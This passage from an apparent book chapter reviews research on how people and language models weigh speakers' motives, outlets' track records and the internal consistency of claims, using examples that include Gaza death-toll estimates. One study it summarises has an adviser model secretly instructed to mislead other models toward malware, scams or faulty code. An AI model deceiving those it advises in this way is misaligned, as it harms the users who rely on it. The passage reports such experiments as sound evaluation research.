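The games above mostly treat the speaker's bias as fixed and known. In ordinary life, listeners also have to judge how much a speaker cares about them. Sperber, Clément and colleagues argue in *Epistemic Vigilance* that people have mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation from others. *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026) distinguishes vigilance toward the source (its competence and goodwill) from vigilance toward the content, much as the Admiralty code rates the source with a letter and the information with a number. It also notes that assurances about the source take no effort to make, so a sceptic learns little from a press office's promise that it is being open with the public.

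Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths (2024), in *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication*, expressed vigilance toward motives as a formula. A speaker recommends something to a listener, and the listener's resulting action gives each of them some reward. The speaker chooses what to say according to a joint reward:

joint reward = λ × listener's reward + (1 − λ) × speaker's reward

The number λ (lambda) runs from 0, for a speaker who cares only about their own gain, to 1, for one who cares only about the listener's. The speaker is more likely to make a statement when its joint reward is higher. The listener then uses Bayes' rule to infer how good the recommended option is likely to be, given the recommendation, the speaker's λ and what the speaker stands to gain.

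A simplified example shows how this produces likelihood ratios. A credit card is worth 1 or 0 to the listener, with equal probability, and the speaker's referral bonus is also worth 1 or 0. The speaker recommends the card with probability 1/(1 + e^(−4R)), where R is the joint reward if the listener takes it. The table gives the probability that a recommended card is good.

| Speaker | No bonus | Bonus |
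|---|---|---|
| Purely selfish (λ = 0) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Half selfish (λ = 0.5) | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Mostly caring (λ = 0.9) | 0.66 | 0.62 |

The bonus removes nearly all the effect of the half-selfish speaker's recommendation, because that speaker might recommend a bad card to get the bonus. It weakens the caring speaker's recommendation much less. The selfish speaker's recommendation leaves the probability at 0.50 with or without a bonus. In Oktar and colleagues' simulations of the full model, a listener facing a purely selfish speaker also kept their original beliefs.

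People sometimes do more than discount a recommendation from an interested source. In one study, 77 adults rated a card recommended by a stranger, neighbour, close friend or romantic partner, who would receive a referral bonus of between nothing and $1,000. When a stranger stood to gain a lot, the average rating fell below neutral. Participants may have suspected that a company paying $1,000 per customer is selling a bad card. That inference would be sensible, but it concerns the card as well as the stranger's motive.

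*Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* (2025) tested the model on more people and added scenarios about houses and medicine. Across 626 participants, the model's average predictions correlated at 0.94 or more with average human ratings in each scenario. A crude rule that subtracts the speaker's incentive from their benevolence explained about as much of the variation, which makes the model's result less impressive.

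A second experiment, with 555 people, distinguished between the two. This time the speaker and listener shared the reward, for instance by splitting the referral bonus. Larger incentives made people trust the recommendation more, as the model predicts, while the crude rule's predictions correlated negatively with the ratings in all three scenarios. So a source's stake is a reason to discount its testimony only to the extent that it conflicts with the listener's interest. The ministry that inflates the depot toll on television has good reason to give its own hospitals an accurate figure when it tells them how many beds to prepare.

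The model could also explain polarisation. Two citizens who reason equally well can hear the same government statement, but if one thinks the government cares about people like them and the other thinks it doesn't, only the first will change their beliefs much.

### Language models as listeners

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, compared language models with this theory in three experiments. In the first, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet estimated the difference between the numbers of blue and yellow dots in a noisy picture. They then saw another player's number, either as advice or as an answer they had secretly "spied", and could revise their estimate. Like human players, both models moved less toward advice than toward a spied answer, and they moved more when the players shared a reward than when they competed. When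 the researchers had the models reason step by step first, the models followed the other player far more than people did, moving over 60% of the way to the other player's number in three of the four cases, compared with about 35% for people.

In the second experiment, the researchers gave ten models the scenarios about cards, houses and medicine. They asked each model to rate how good the recommended option was and, separately, how caring each speaker was and how attractive each incentive was. They then compared the model's verdicts on the options with human verdicts and with the formula's predictions from the model's own ratings of speakers and incentives. The second comparison measures whether a model's verdicts are consistent with those ratings, not whether the ratings are accurate.

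| Model | Correlation with people | Correlation with the formula |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.64 | 0.33 |

Three smaller models did worse than the large non-reasoning ones on both measures. More surprisingly, the reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, also scored low. DeepSeek-R1's correlation with the formula was 0.79 when it received the recommendation itself. When it was helping a user who had received one, as a chatbot answering questions about a war always is, the correlation was −0.14.

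For the third experiment, the researchers took 300 sponsored segments from YouTube videos, removed the brand names, and asked three of the models about the product, the sponsorship deal and the channel. The correlations with the formula now ranged from −0.01 to 0.19. The prompts in the simpler scenarios had stated who was speaking and what they would earn. Here the models had to work this out from a conversational transcript, and the results were worse for longer transcripts. Wu and colleagues did not test human viewers, who might not have done much better. The models may also have been using signs of the speaker's competence, which the formula ignores.

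Adding a sentence that asked the model to consider the channel's intentions and incentives significantly improved the correlation in 8 of 12 combinations of model and prompt, but the highest correlation was only 0.31. The models evidently had some ability that they did not use unprompted, but the reminder brought out only part of what they had shown in the tidy scenarios.

### Newer models

Those models are now old, but two studies from 2026 found similar weaknesses in recent ones. *Persuaded, Not Informed* (Balakavi, 2026) used 100 sales-call transcripts from a benchmark for business software. In all 100 calls the salesperson assured the customer that the installation date was feasible, and in 76 that the order fitted the budget. In 31 cases the company's price list or installation policy contradicted the salesperson's assurance. Given only the transcript, seven models, including GPT-5,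 Claude Fable 5.1 and Qwen 3.8 Max, approved the deal in 87% to 97% of those cases.

By Balakavi's counts, an ideal listener would have ignored both of the salesperson's assurances. The salesperson promised in every call that the date was feasible, whether or not it was, so the likelihood ratio was exactly 1. The salesperson said the order fitted the budget in 57 of the 77 calls where it did and in 19 of the 23 where it didn't, for a ratio of about 0.9, which is indistinguishable from 1 in such a small sample.

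It is less clear that the salesperson's assurances misled the models. Most deals were sound on both points, so a model that ignored the salesperson and assumed each deal was sound would have made the same mistakes on those 31. Balakavi did not test transcripts with the assurances removed. When given the price list and policy, GPT-4o-mini caught more bad deals but raised so many false alarms that its share of fully correct answers fell from 41% to 18%. When the model extracted the quantities and dates and ordinary code checked them, the combination caught 28 of the 31 bad deals.

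*Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) provides clearer evidence, because the researchers controlled the adviser. Six recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.5, had to find a safe download among malware sites, choose the best deal among listings that included a scam, or pick the code change that fixed a security hole. Another model advised them under secret instructions to either help or mislead. Misleading advice lowered the success rate by an average of 41 percentage points, and helpful advice raised it by 20.

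When the researchers asked the same models to rate the advised action from −1 (harmful) to 1 (ideal), misleading advice averaged −0.47 and helpful advice 0.54. So the models could generally tell bad advice from good but did not act on the difference. A warning that the adviser might be manipulative recovered 18 points on average. A program that kept a running estimate of the adviser's usefulness and combined it with the model's own unadvised choice recovered 36. With an honest adviser, however, both remedies lowered success rates by 16 to 17 points. The models could partly check the answers to these tasks themselves, which is rarely possible with a death toll in a distant town.

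### Charitable readings of motive

Vigilance also requires a listener to suspect a bad motive when nobody has pointed one out. Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, gave models a story about a doctor who discovers that a colleague is billing an insurer for treatments never given. In some versions the doctor reports the fraud, and the models rated the doctor's motives on a six-point scale. They compared the models' ratings with those people gave in earlier studies.

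Compared with people, Gemma 4 12B, a small open-weight model, rated a doctor who reported a colleague as less self-interested (by 0.9 to 1.2 points), less intent on harming the colleague, and more concerned for others. Four Claude models and five models from an earlier study showed broadly the same pattern. The difference was starker in a similar story where people and Gemma explained the whistleblower's behaviour in their own words. Between 8% and 16% of people, depending on the version, mentioned a wish to harm or embarrass colleagues, compared with at most 1% of Gemma's answers. When the researchers added a sentence giving the whistleblower a grudge, 55% to 93% of Gemma's answers mentioned such a wish.

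The researchers trained probes, which are simple statistical readouts of a model's internal activity, to detect each motive and check whether Gemma was forming suspicions but leaving them out of its answers. The probes detected little malice or self-interest beyond what the ratings already expressed, but the ratings for duty and concern for others went well beyond what the probes detected. The charitable ratings therefore seem to result from both weak internal signals of bad motives and exaggerated reports of good ones. However, the probes can detect only one kind of internal signal, and the researchers could apply them only to Gemma.

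People's suspicions don't establish whether a source is telling the truth, and a whistleblower is an unusually sympathetic figure. Gemma wasn't lenient toward everyone, since it judged a doctor who stayed silent more harshly than people did, and it might judge a ministry at war less generously than a doctor who exposes fraud. But its response to the grudge fits the YouTube sponsorship results, where the models took more account of motives once the prompt mentioned them. A news story that repeats the government's account of the depot explosion without mentioning that the army may have stored shells there omits the fact that would give a model reason to doubt that account.

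## Source reliability: track records, outlet ratings and how models use them

A reader who can't judge a source's motives can still check how often it has been right. Reliability is how far people can trust a source in general, judged by its record, access and competence. The record has to cover the kind of claim in question.

A source's interests and political leaning can make it less reliable, but a reader can't infer from them how often it errs. A listed company has a large interest in its profits but usually reports them correctly, because auditors check the accounts. A blogger with no stake in a war can get the casualty figures badly wrong through carelessness.

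A source can have a good accuracy score even when its claims are weak evidence. Suppose that investigators have established the causes of eight earlier explosions in the depot war. Rebel drones caused five of them, and the government's press office blamed drones for all five, but also for two of the other three. The office was right six times out of eight. However, it blamed drones in 100% of the cases where they were responsible and 67% of the cases where they weren't, so the likelihood ratio of its accusation is only 1.5. Its score is high mainly because drone strikes are common in this war.

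A reader can also correct for the office's habit of inflating death tolls. Suppose it overstated the toll in six of the eight explosions, typically by a factor of two. Halving its figure of 60 gives an estimate of about 30 deaths, close to the clerk's 31. This correction would stop working if the office learned that readers were halving its numbers, because it could inflate them further to compensate. Exact figures fail in a cheap-talk game for the same reason.

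### The Gaza Health Ministry's death counts

Hamas, the armed movement that has fought Israel since October 2023, runs the health ministry in Gaza, so the ministry has an interest in how many deaths the world attributes to Israel. According to Reuters (2026), Israel argued for years that this interest made the ministry's figures untrustworthy, while the United Nations accepted them as accurate.

The ministry publishes the names and ages of the dead. L'Orient Today's *More than 70,000 killed in Gaza* describes a list of more than 2,000 pages, released in July 2025, that also gave civil registration numbers. Falsifying such a list is riskier than falsifying a bare total, because opponents can search it for people who are alive or never existed.

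The most direct check on the total is a household survey. In *Violent and non-violent death tolls for the Gaza conflict*, Spagat, Pedersen and colleagues (2026) asked 2,000 families around New Year 2025 what had happened to each person who lived with them the day before the war. They estimated 75,200 violent deaths up to 5 January 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 63,600 to 86,800. The ministry had reported about 49,090, 35% fewer. Women, children and people over 64 made up 56.2% of the violent deaths in the survey and 54.0% in the ministry's records.

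An undercount is plausible because the collapse of the health system disrupted death registration, as UN Women's *The cost of war in Gaza on women and girls* (2026) points out. The ministry's toll also leaves out the missing, according to Camino Gonzalez's *Israel broadly accepts Gaza ministry death toll* (2026).

Jamaluddine and colleagues had reached a similar result for the period to June 2024 with capture–recapture, a method that estimates a total from the overlap between incomplete lists. If one list has 300 names, another has 200, and 100 names appear on both, the first list includes half of the people on the second. It probably includes about half of all deaths, which suggests a total of 600. Using three lists, the researchers estimated 64,260 deaths, and the ministry's count was about 39% lower. This is a weaker check than the survey, because two of the three lists came from the ministry.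 The Max Planck Institute for Demographic Research put the toll to the end of 2024 at 78,318, according to Middle East Eye's *Gaza death toll was third higher*.

The demographer Sergio DellaPergola and the researcher Mark Zlochin criticized the survey in a letter to the journal that published it, as Eyal (2026) reported in *Top demographers challenge Gaza mortality study, warn of possible double counting*. They argued that location data showed interviewers keeping to main roads and sometimes working outside their assigned areas, and that relatives in separated families might have reported the same death twice. They also objected that one team recorded about a quarter of the violent deaths despite visiting only a small fraction of the households.

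Spagat and colleagues had already recalculated the estimate without that team's data. It falls to 64,100, and even the lower end of its confidence interval, 54,100, is above the ministry's count. They attribute the team's high number to shelters that gave priority to bereaved families and to heavily attacked areas. To prevent double counting, they told interviewers to record only people who had lived together before the war. The households in the sample were slightly smaller than average, which suggests that respondents weren't adding relatives. The complaint about main roads is harder to dismiss, since poor sampling could push the estimate either way. But the error would have to exceed a third of the estimate for the ministry's total to look inflated.

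The breakdown of the dead is more open to dispute. The ministry doesn't separate combatants from civilians, and the share of women, children and old people doesn't show how many of the dead were civilians, because many civilians are men of fighting age. Aizenberg (2026), in *Everything You Need to Know About Gaza’s Fatality Numbers*, argues that Hamas conceals its military losses. By Aizenberg's account, Hamas first admitted to losing 48 fighters in the 2009 war, then months later to losing between 600 and 700, which matched Israel's estimate. Aizenberg also says that Hamas at first claimed that 70% of the dead in the present war were women and children, then lowered the share to roughly half.

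Yet Aizenberg accepts that the overall totals in earlier wars fell within a plausible range. That concession deserves extra weight because it is a statement against interest.

Figures for a single incident deserve more caution than the totals. Aizenberg's example is the explosion at Al-Ahli hospital in October 2023, for which Hamas claimed more than 500 deaths. Aizenberg says that a rocket from another Palestinian armed group caused it and that far fewer people died. Nobody can compile a list of names from rubble within hours, so a good record on totals compiled over months is little evidence that a figure released that quickly is accurate. The government's figure of 60 at the depot is of this kind.

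In January 2026 Israeli media quoted senior officers who put Gaza's death toll at around 70,000. The army's spokesperson, Nadav Shoshani, replied that the reports "do not reflect official data", according to The New Arab's *Israel denies accepting Gaza health ministry death toll*. Israel has published no count of its own but has maintained that it killed two to three civilians for every militant, according to The American Israelite's *IDF official says 71,000 killed in Gaza war*. Shortly before the October 2025 ceasefire, the army said it had killed at least 22,000 combatants, a claim repeated in the Washington Examiner's *Israel accepts Gaza Health Ministry’s estimate of 70,000 Palestinians killed during war*.

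Together, Israel's own figures imply a total of at least 66,000 to 88,000 deaths, and the ministry's count at the time, 71,667, falls inside that range. The two sides therefore seem to disagree much less about how many people died than about who they were. The ministry's toll had reached 73,098 by July 2026, according to *Death toll in Gaza rises to 73,098 since beginning of Israeli aggression* (2026), a report from WAFA, the official Palestinian news agency.

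A chatbot that discounted the total because Hamas runs the ministry would be judging the ministry by its interest and ignoring its track record. The evidence supports treating the total as a probable minimum. It doesn't support the same confidence in a toll announced on the night of an explosion, and the ministry's total doesn't show how many of the dead were fighters.

### Who rates news outlets

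Few readers have time to compile such a record for every newspaper, so they may rely on widely used services that rate outlets, such as NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC). According to *Decoding AI Judgment* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025), human evaluators at both apply criteria such as factual accuracy, transparency and editorial independence. NewsGuard's criteria also cover editorial standards and correction policies. MBFC gives each outlet a political bias label, a five-level grade for factual reporting (from low to very high), and an overall credibility rating of low, medium or high. The overall rating depends on factual accuracy, bias, and the site's traffic and age.

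MBFC's overall rating mixes political leaning with reliability. An accurate paper can score lower because it is openly socialist or conservative, and a careful new paper can score lower because it has few readers. There is some reason for this, since a slanted outlet may leave out inconvenient facts and a new one has a short record. But the grade for factual reporting is a better guide to how often an outlet's statements are true.

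Anyone who rates political outlets can be accused of partisanship, and the overall results can't show whether the accusation is true. If a service marked 60% of right-wing outlets and 30% of left-wing ones as unreliable, the raters might be biased or the outlets might have different track records. To find out, someone would have to check articles from both groups without knowing who published them.

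Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2026), in *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?*, built an automatic system that rates outlets without using their names. It uses language models to assess whether each article is factual, biased, propagandistic or misleadingly titled, with web searches to check the facts. Articles from an outlet's most recent year get full weight, those from the year before get half, those from two years before get a third, and so on. On 300 outlets, this weighting raised the accuracy of the predicted grade for factual reporting from 90% to 95%, so an outlet's record does seem to become less relevant with age.

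The system's results can't show that the raters are nonpartisan, though, because the researchers trained it on MBFC's grades and scored it against them. If MBFC were too harsh on one side, a system that imitated it perfectly would be too harsh on that side as well.

An outlet's rating also covers only what the outlet itself asserts. When a careful newspaper writes that the government reports 60 deaths at the depot, the newspaper's reliability is a reason to believe that the government said so. The credibility of the figure itself depends on the government's reliability, so a model should not give it the newspaper's rating.

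### What an outlet's name does to a model's judgement

Loru and colleagues tested how three models from 2024 rated 2,302 news sites from the text of each homepage alone. The models flagged 85% to 97% of the sites that NewsGuard considered unreliable. They were worse at recognising the sites it considered reliable, and GPT-4o mini flagged a third of those as unreliable. All three models made this mistake substantially more often with right-leaning sites than with centrist or left-leaning ones.

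Homepage content may explain some of this. When the models listed the words that had decided their verdicts on unreliable sites, "Trump" and "Biden" were among the most common. On this basis, a site full of political headlines looks more dubious than one full of local news, even if its headlines are accurate. If NewsGuard's ratings are sound, the models were penalising these sites for their politics or their subject matter.

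Yang and Menczer asked nine models to rate outlets from their names alone. According to Eldifrawi and colleagues, the models' ratings correlated at 0.79 with one another but only about 0.50 with those of human experts. Agreement among several chatbots about a newspaper is therefore weak evidence that they are right, because they may have learned the same reputation from the same texts.

Liao and Cao (2026), in *Brand-as-Memory*, isolated the effect of an outlet's name on models that read images. They made screenshots of six plain news articles and changed only the masthead, using those of eight British and American outlets. They asked whether each screenshot came from a credible, trustworthy news source and compared the model's scores for "yes" and "no". On the model they studied most closely, the probability of "yes" relative to "no" was about 0.998 for the New York Times and about 0.01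 for the National Enquirer.

The model's ranking correlated at 0.88 with MBFC's ratings, though eight outlets are too few for a precise estimate. The ranking also had some clear errors. The Daily Mail scored about 0.81 and ranked above the Daily Mirror, but MBFC rates the Mail low and the Mirror higher. Liao and Cao conclude that the learned reputations are mostly warranted, with local mistakes.

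They also wrote well-sourced and suspicious versions of the same facts, and the outlet's name affected the answer about 1.8 times as much as the sourcing did. The question asked about the source, so it was proper to consider the name. The result would be more worrying if the question had been whether the article was true. Khan and colleagues, whose experiments Liao and Cao describe, found that text-only models' preferences for particular sources could outweigh content and persisted even when the prompt told the models to ignore the source.

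### Identical texts from authors of different nationality

*Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025) compared ratings of identical statements while changing only the named author. Four models wrote 4,800 short statements on 24 disputed topics, then rated how far they agreed with each one, first with no author named and then with various invented authors, such as "a person" or "a person from China". When no author was named, average agreement was above 90% for every pairing of models.

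Attributing the statements to a person from China lowered agreement in all four models. The drop was largest in DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, at about 6 points overall and 24 points on international relations. On those topics, agreement dropped by 14 points in Grok 2 and by less than 3 in OpenAI's o3-mini. In one case, DeepSeek's agreement with a statement in favour of Taiwan's independence was 85% when it was attributed to "a person" and 0% when the author was Chinese. Grok 2's agreement with a defence of public healthcare also fell, from 95% when it was attributed to "a person" to 0% when the author was American.

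Germani and Spitale suggest that the models' ratings depend on whether a statement matches the view of the author's government, which the author is expected to share. DeepSeek's explanation fits this, since it included the objection that a Chinese person should support the One-China principle. If so, nationality shifted the ratings in the wrong direction. A Chinese writer who supports Taiwan's independence is departing from the official line, often at some risk, so the statement is better evidence of sincere belief than the same words from someone who faces no such risk. The author's nationality has no bearing on whether the argument is sound.

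The experiment had older models rate opinions, so it doesn't show how a current model would treat a Chinese and an American witness who gave conflicting accounts of a fact.

### Recognising the better source without using it

The experiments with names can't show whether models use a source's record, because a famous name brings many other associations. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) used anonymous observers and stated each observer's record. They wrote 500 fictional scenarios and tested 13 models.

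In a typical scenario, one observer reports that a binder is in the upper cabinet and another says it is in the lower one. The first observer was right in seven of eight earlier cases that someone checked, and the second in four of eight. The researchers ask which observer has the better record and, in a separate conversation, which location the evidence supports. They then swap the two records, change nothing else, and ask again.

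The history-swap effect is the change in how often the model chooses the second observer's answer when that observer gets the better record:

effect = P(second answer | second observer has the better record) − P(second answer | first observer has it)

A model that always follows the better record has an effect of 100 percentage points, and a model whose choices don't depend on the records has an effect of 0. The table shows results on the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios for the eight models that nearly always recognised the better record. The independence column shows how much the choice changed when reports came from separate original records instead of a shared one. In the last column, a negative number means the model favoured the report it read last.

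| Model | Recognised the better record | History-swap effect | Effect of independence | Effect of text order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 0.4 | −8.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | 0.7 | 8.7 | −43.7 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 99.7% | 4.0 | 5.2 | −28.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 70.2 | −13.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 55.0 | −2.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 | 18.3 | 5.7 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 | 26.9 | 1.0 |
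| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | 0.7 | −0.2 |

Qwen3.8-27B identified the better observer in 99.5% of cases but never changed its choice as a result, while GPT-6 Sol reversed its choice every time. Occasional misidentification doesn't explain the gap. When Zhang and colleagues looked only at scenarios where Qwen3.5-27B had identified the better observer both times, its effect was still only 0.7 points. The other five models were smaller and worse at identifying the better record, and none had an effect above 9 points.

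GPT-6 Sol's complete reversal is what a careful reasoner would do if the two reports were otherwise equal, so it need not be blind deference. On a yes-or-no question, an observer who is right seven times in eight has a likelihood ratio of about 7, and one who is right half the time has a ratio of 1. That makes the better observer's answer about 88% likely, and someone who has to choose should choose it every time. The test records only the model's choice, so it can't show whether GPT-6 Sol would have been 60% or 99% sure.

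Each scenario also contains a trusted record from earlier in the day, and the observers' evidence only partly identifies the object, so a model could reasonably stay with the earlier record. This may partly explain why some models showed no effect. Some of the difference between Qwen and GPT-6 Sol may also come from how the models ran, because the Qwen models answered without step-by-step reasoning, while the commercial models ran on their makers' normal settings.

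GPT-5.4 barely used the observers' track records but responded strongly to independence. GPT-6 Sol showed almost no effect of independence in the main test, but in a separate comparison its choices changed by 42 points depending on whether two messengers relayed one observation or two. A single score for "source judgement" would hide these differences. Once the researchers added a trusted record that settled the question, all eight models in the table were right at least 96% of the time. The models differed mainly in how they handled evidence still in dispute, as the evidence for contested claims usually is.

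### Reminding a model what it already knows

Zhang and colleagues then tried to make three Qwen models use the records by inserting text just before the question. The text contained no new evidence. One version restated the facts about each source in prose, and another set out the same facts as a ledger. A further version added general instructions to the ledger. The model was to consider each source's record, the quality and independence of the evidence, and the time of the events. It was not to count repeated reports as separate confirmation or let the order of the text determine its answer. The table gives the history-swap effect on all 500 scenarios.

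| Text added before the question | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| Irrelevant text of similar length | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Facts restated in prose | 0.2 | 25.6 | 13.6 |
| Facts in a ledger | 0.2 | 25.2 | 17.8 |
| Ledger and rule | 0.6 | 64.4 | 65.0 |

For the two larger models, restating the facts helped, the rule helped much more, and the ledger format made little difference to the use of records. These models already had the information but apparently needed an explicit statement that it was relevant. The smallest model never used the records, although the rule made it more sensitive to whether reports had separate origins.

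The preference for the last report shrank even when the added text was irrelevant. In Qwen3.5-27B, the effect of text order fell from 42 points to 16 with irrelevant text and to 7 with the restated facts. Developers who compare a prompt only with no prompt could credit their wording for an improvement that any extra text would have produced.

The rule is easy to add to a chatbot's instructions, but the experiment supplied a clean score out of eight for each observer, and real disputes rarely come with such scores. A model answering a question about Gaza or the depot would have to find earlier claims of the same kind, learn how they turned out, and work out the score itself. These results don't show that a one-sentence instruction can make it do that.

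### Justified differences and prejudice

A model is justified in treating two sources differently when they differ in a way that affects how likely each is to be right about the kind of claim in question. Track record, access to information, competence and conflicts of interest can all affect this. Treating the sources differently is prejudice when the difference doesn't affect their reliability on that kind of claim, or when the model gives it more weight than the evidence supports.

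Group membership can be legitimate evidence about a source with no record of its own. Suppose a country's state-owned outlets have been right about military matters 40% of the time, and a reader gives this average the weight of ten checked claims. The reader's estimate for a new state-owned outlet starts at 40%. If 45 of the outlet's first 50 checked claims are right, the estimate becomes (4 + 45) / (10 + 50), or about 82%. The group's record still counts, but much less than the outlet's own. Although 40% was a fair starting estimate, it would be prejudice for a model to keep it despite the outlet's record.

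This suggests two tests for models. When two sources have equal records, swapping their names shouldn't change the model's judgement. When their records differ, swapping the records but keeping the names should change the judgement to match. A model can't reliably pass the first test if it doesn't recognize equal records, and several models in the benchmark often didn't. When both observers had been right seven times out of eight, GPT-5.4 identified their records as equal only 4% of the time, Claude Opus 4.7 32% of the time and GPT-6 Sol 99% of the time.

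A fair model judges left-wing and right-wing outlets by the same kinds of evidence, applied in the same way. If one side's outlets have worse records, the model will trust fewer of them, but it still has to be ready to believe an outlet on that side that has a good record.

State-owned media are a difficult case because ownership, interest and record tend to go together. Forum AI, a startup that evaluates chatbots, asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions and published the results in May 2026. The chatbots cited state-controlled outlets such as China's Global Times and Russia's RT in 35% of their answers on foreign policy, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*. The share was 51% for ChatGPT and 44% for Grok.

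Forum AI, which benefits if people believe chatbots need outside evaluators, graded the answers with its own AI model. Anthropic asked to see the underlying data. By the reasoning above, Forum AI's interest is no reason to reject the figures, but it makes access to the data more important.

Counting citations also doesn't distinguish good uses of a source from bad ones. Global Times is a suitable source for what the Chinese government wants foreigners to believe about Taiwan, and an answer that leaves this out may be worse. But if an answer cites the paper as its only evidence for how many ships took part in an exercise, the reader needs to know who owns the paper and how its earlier ship counts compared with those of other observers.

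## Claim credibility: internal checks and independent confirmation

A reader who knows nothing about a source can still check whether its claim is consistent with itself and with known limits, and whether independent evidence agrees with it. Both checks bear on the claim's credibility, which the Admiralty code records as a number.

The internal check often needs only arithmetic. Suppose the government added that 62.5% of the 60 people killed at the depot were women. That makes 37.5 women, so at least one of the two figures is wrong. The claim would also fail if the government said that all 60 worked the night shift and the depot employed only 25 people.

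Failing a consistency check is much stronger evidence than passing one, because most people who invent figures can also make them add up. Suppose 98% of true reports and 80% of false ones are consistent. A consistent report then has a likelihood ratio of 0.98/0.80, or about 1.2, which barely changes the odds that it is true. An inconsistent report has a ratio of 0.02/0.20, which cuts those odds to a tenth.

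### Impossible statistics in a group chat

Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, tested whether language models make such checks when sources disagree. They wrote workplace chat threads in which a senior manager, an outside institution, an in-house analyst and a third party each estimated the same number. The number was either the share of customers a company keeps, the return on an advertising campaign, or the share of a county's residents with a disease. The model then gave its own estimate.

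The researchers varied several features of the threads, including which sources agreed and how the analyst presented the estimate. In some versions, the analyst gave only the number. In others, the analyst described a suitable method and included valid statistics, impossible statistics or none. In the rest, the analyst used impressive jargon to describe a method that didn't fit the task.

In the customer scenario, the analyst estimated retention at 75% from data on 2,400 accounts. The valid version gave a 95% confidence interval of 72% to 78%, while the impossible version gave 74.97% to 75.03%, which would require about eight million accounts. In the advertising scenario, the analyst reported a p-value (the probability of getting a result at least that strong by chance) about a tenth of the smallest value the experiment could produce. In the disease scenario, the analyst reported a correlation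 of 0.97, higher than such noisy data allow.

An index measures how far the model followed the analyst:

influence = (model's estimate − average of the other sources) / (analyst's estimate − average of the other sources)

An index of 0 means that the model gave the others' average, and 1 means that it gave the analyst's figure. If the others average 46% and the analyst says 75%, a model that answers 60.5% has an index of 0.5.

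The six models were Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4, and the open-weight models Qwen3 32B and OLMo 3.1 32B Think. When the analyst disagreed with everyone else, the index averaged about 0.11 for a bare number, 0.56 for a suitable method with valid statistics, and 0.51 for the same method with impossible statistics. Much of the increase came from the description of the method, which is reasonable to credit. Valid statistics increased the analyst's influence further, and impossible ones added about 74% as much. Unsuitable methods added little, so jargon alone doesn't explain the increase.

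The same models could find some of these errors when reviewing was their only task. When the researchers showed them only the analyst's message and asked for a statistical review, all six identified the exact problem with the narrow interval at least 95% of the time. Five identified the excessive correlation at least 75% of the time, while GPT-5.4 did so 20% of the time. None identified the impossible p-value more than 23% of the time, so the models mostly lacked the ability to catch that error. Because they also criticised every valid claim, a complaint was informative only if it named the right flaw.

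In the chat threads, the five models whose reasoning the researchers could read questioned the narrow interval in only 12% to 29% of cases, and often relied on the analyst even when they did. Opus 4.5 once called the interval "extraordinarily narrow" but still described the analyst's figure as the "most methodologically rigorous" and answered 75%.

That answer is easier to defend than it looks, because an analyst who has data on 2,400 accounts and gets the interval wrong may still have a better estimate than a manager with a hunch. It is harder to justify giving the analyst more influence for reporting impossible statistics than for reporting none. The models did this less consistently when the researchers asked only which source was most credible. Four models chose the analyst more often when the analyst gave impossible statistics than when the analyst described a method without statistics,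 but Opus 4.5 chose the analyst less often (84% instead of 97%), as did Sonnet 4.5 by a small margin.

### What a checklist changed

Pradhan and Goley then added instructions to the prompt. Asking the models to think carefully and evaluate every source critically had almost no effect. The most specific instruction was a checklist for comparing each source's precision with its sample size, its correlations with known ceilings, and its method with the study design. They told the model to give less weight to any source that failed. The table shows the analyst's influence with and without the checklist.

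| Model | Impossible statistics, no checklist | Impossible statistics, checklist | Valid statistics, no checklist | Valid statistics, checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.19 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| OLMo 3.1 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.54 |

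The researchers conclude that the checklist produced general distrust instead of discernment. The three models that gave much less weight to impossible statistics (Opus, Sonnet and GPT-5.4) also gave less weight to valid ones, though GPT-5.4 did so only slightly. Qwen and OLMo gave more weight to both.

The checklist did help the models tell valid statistics from impossible ones. The gap between the two widened in all six models, from an average of 0.04 to 0.18. But the checklist also led Opus and Sonnet to discount a good deal of sound evidence. It also listed the exact errors the researchers had planted, and a company deploying a chatbot wouldn't know in advance which errors to list.

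To look inside the models, the researchers trained probes on Qwen and OLMo. When the analyst's message appeared alone, probes trained on one scenario could generally separate valid from impossible statistics in another, scoring 0.87 for Qwen and 0.88 for OLMo, where 0.5 is chance. In the full thread, those scores fell to 0.52 and 0.56, while probes for whether the method suited the task still scored 0.83 and 0.92. This difference may arise because published statistics are nearly always consistent, so the training text contains few inconsistent examples to learn from.

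### Disclosed conflicts of interest

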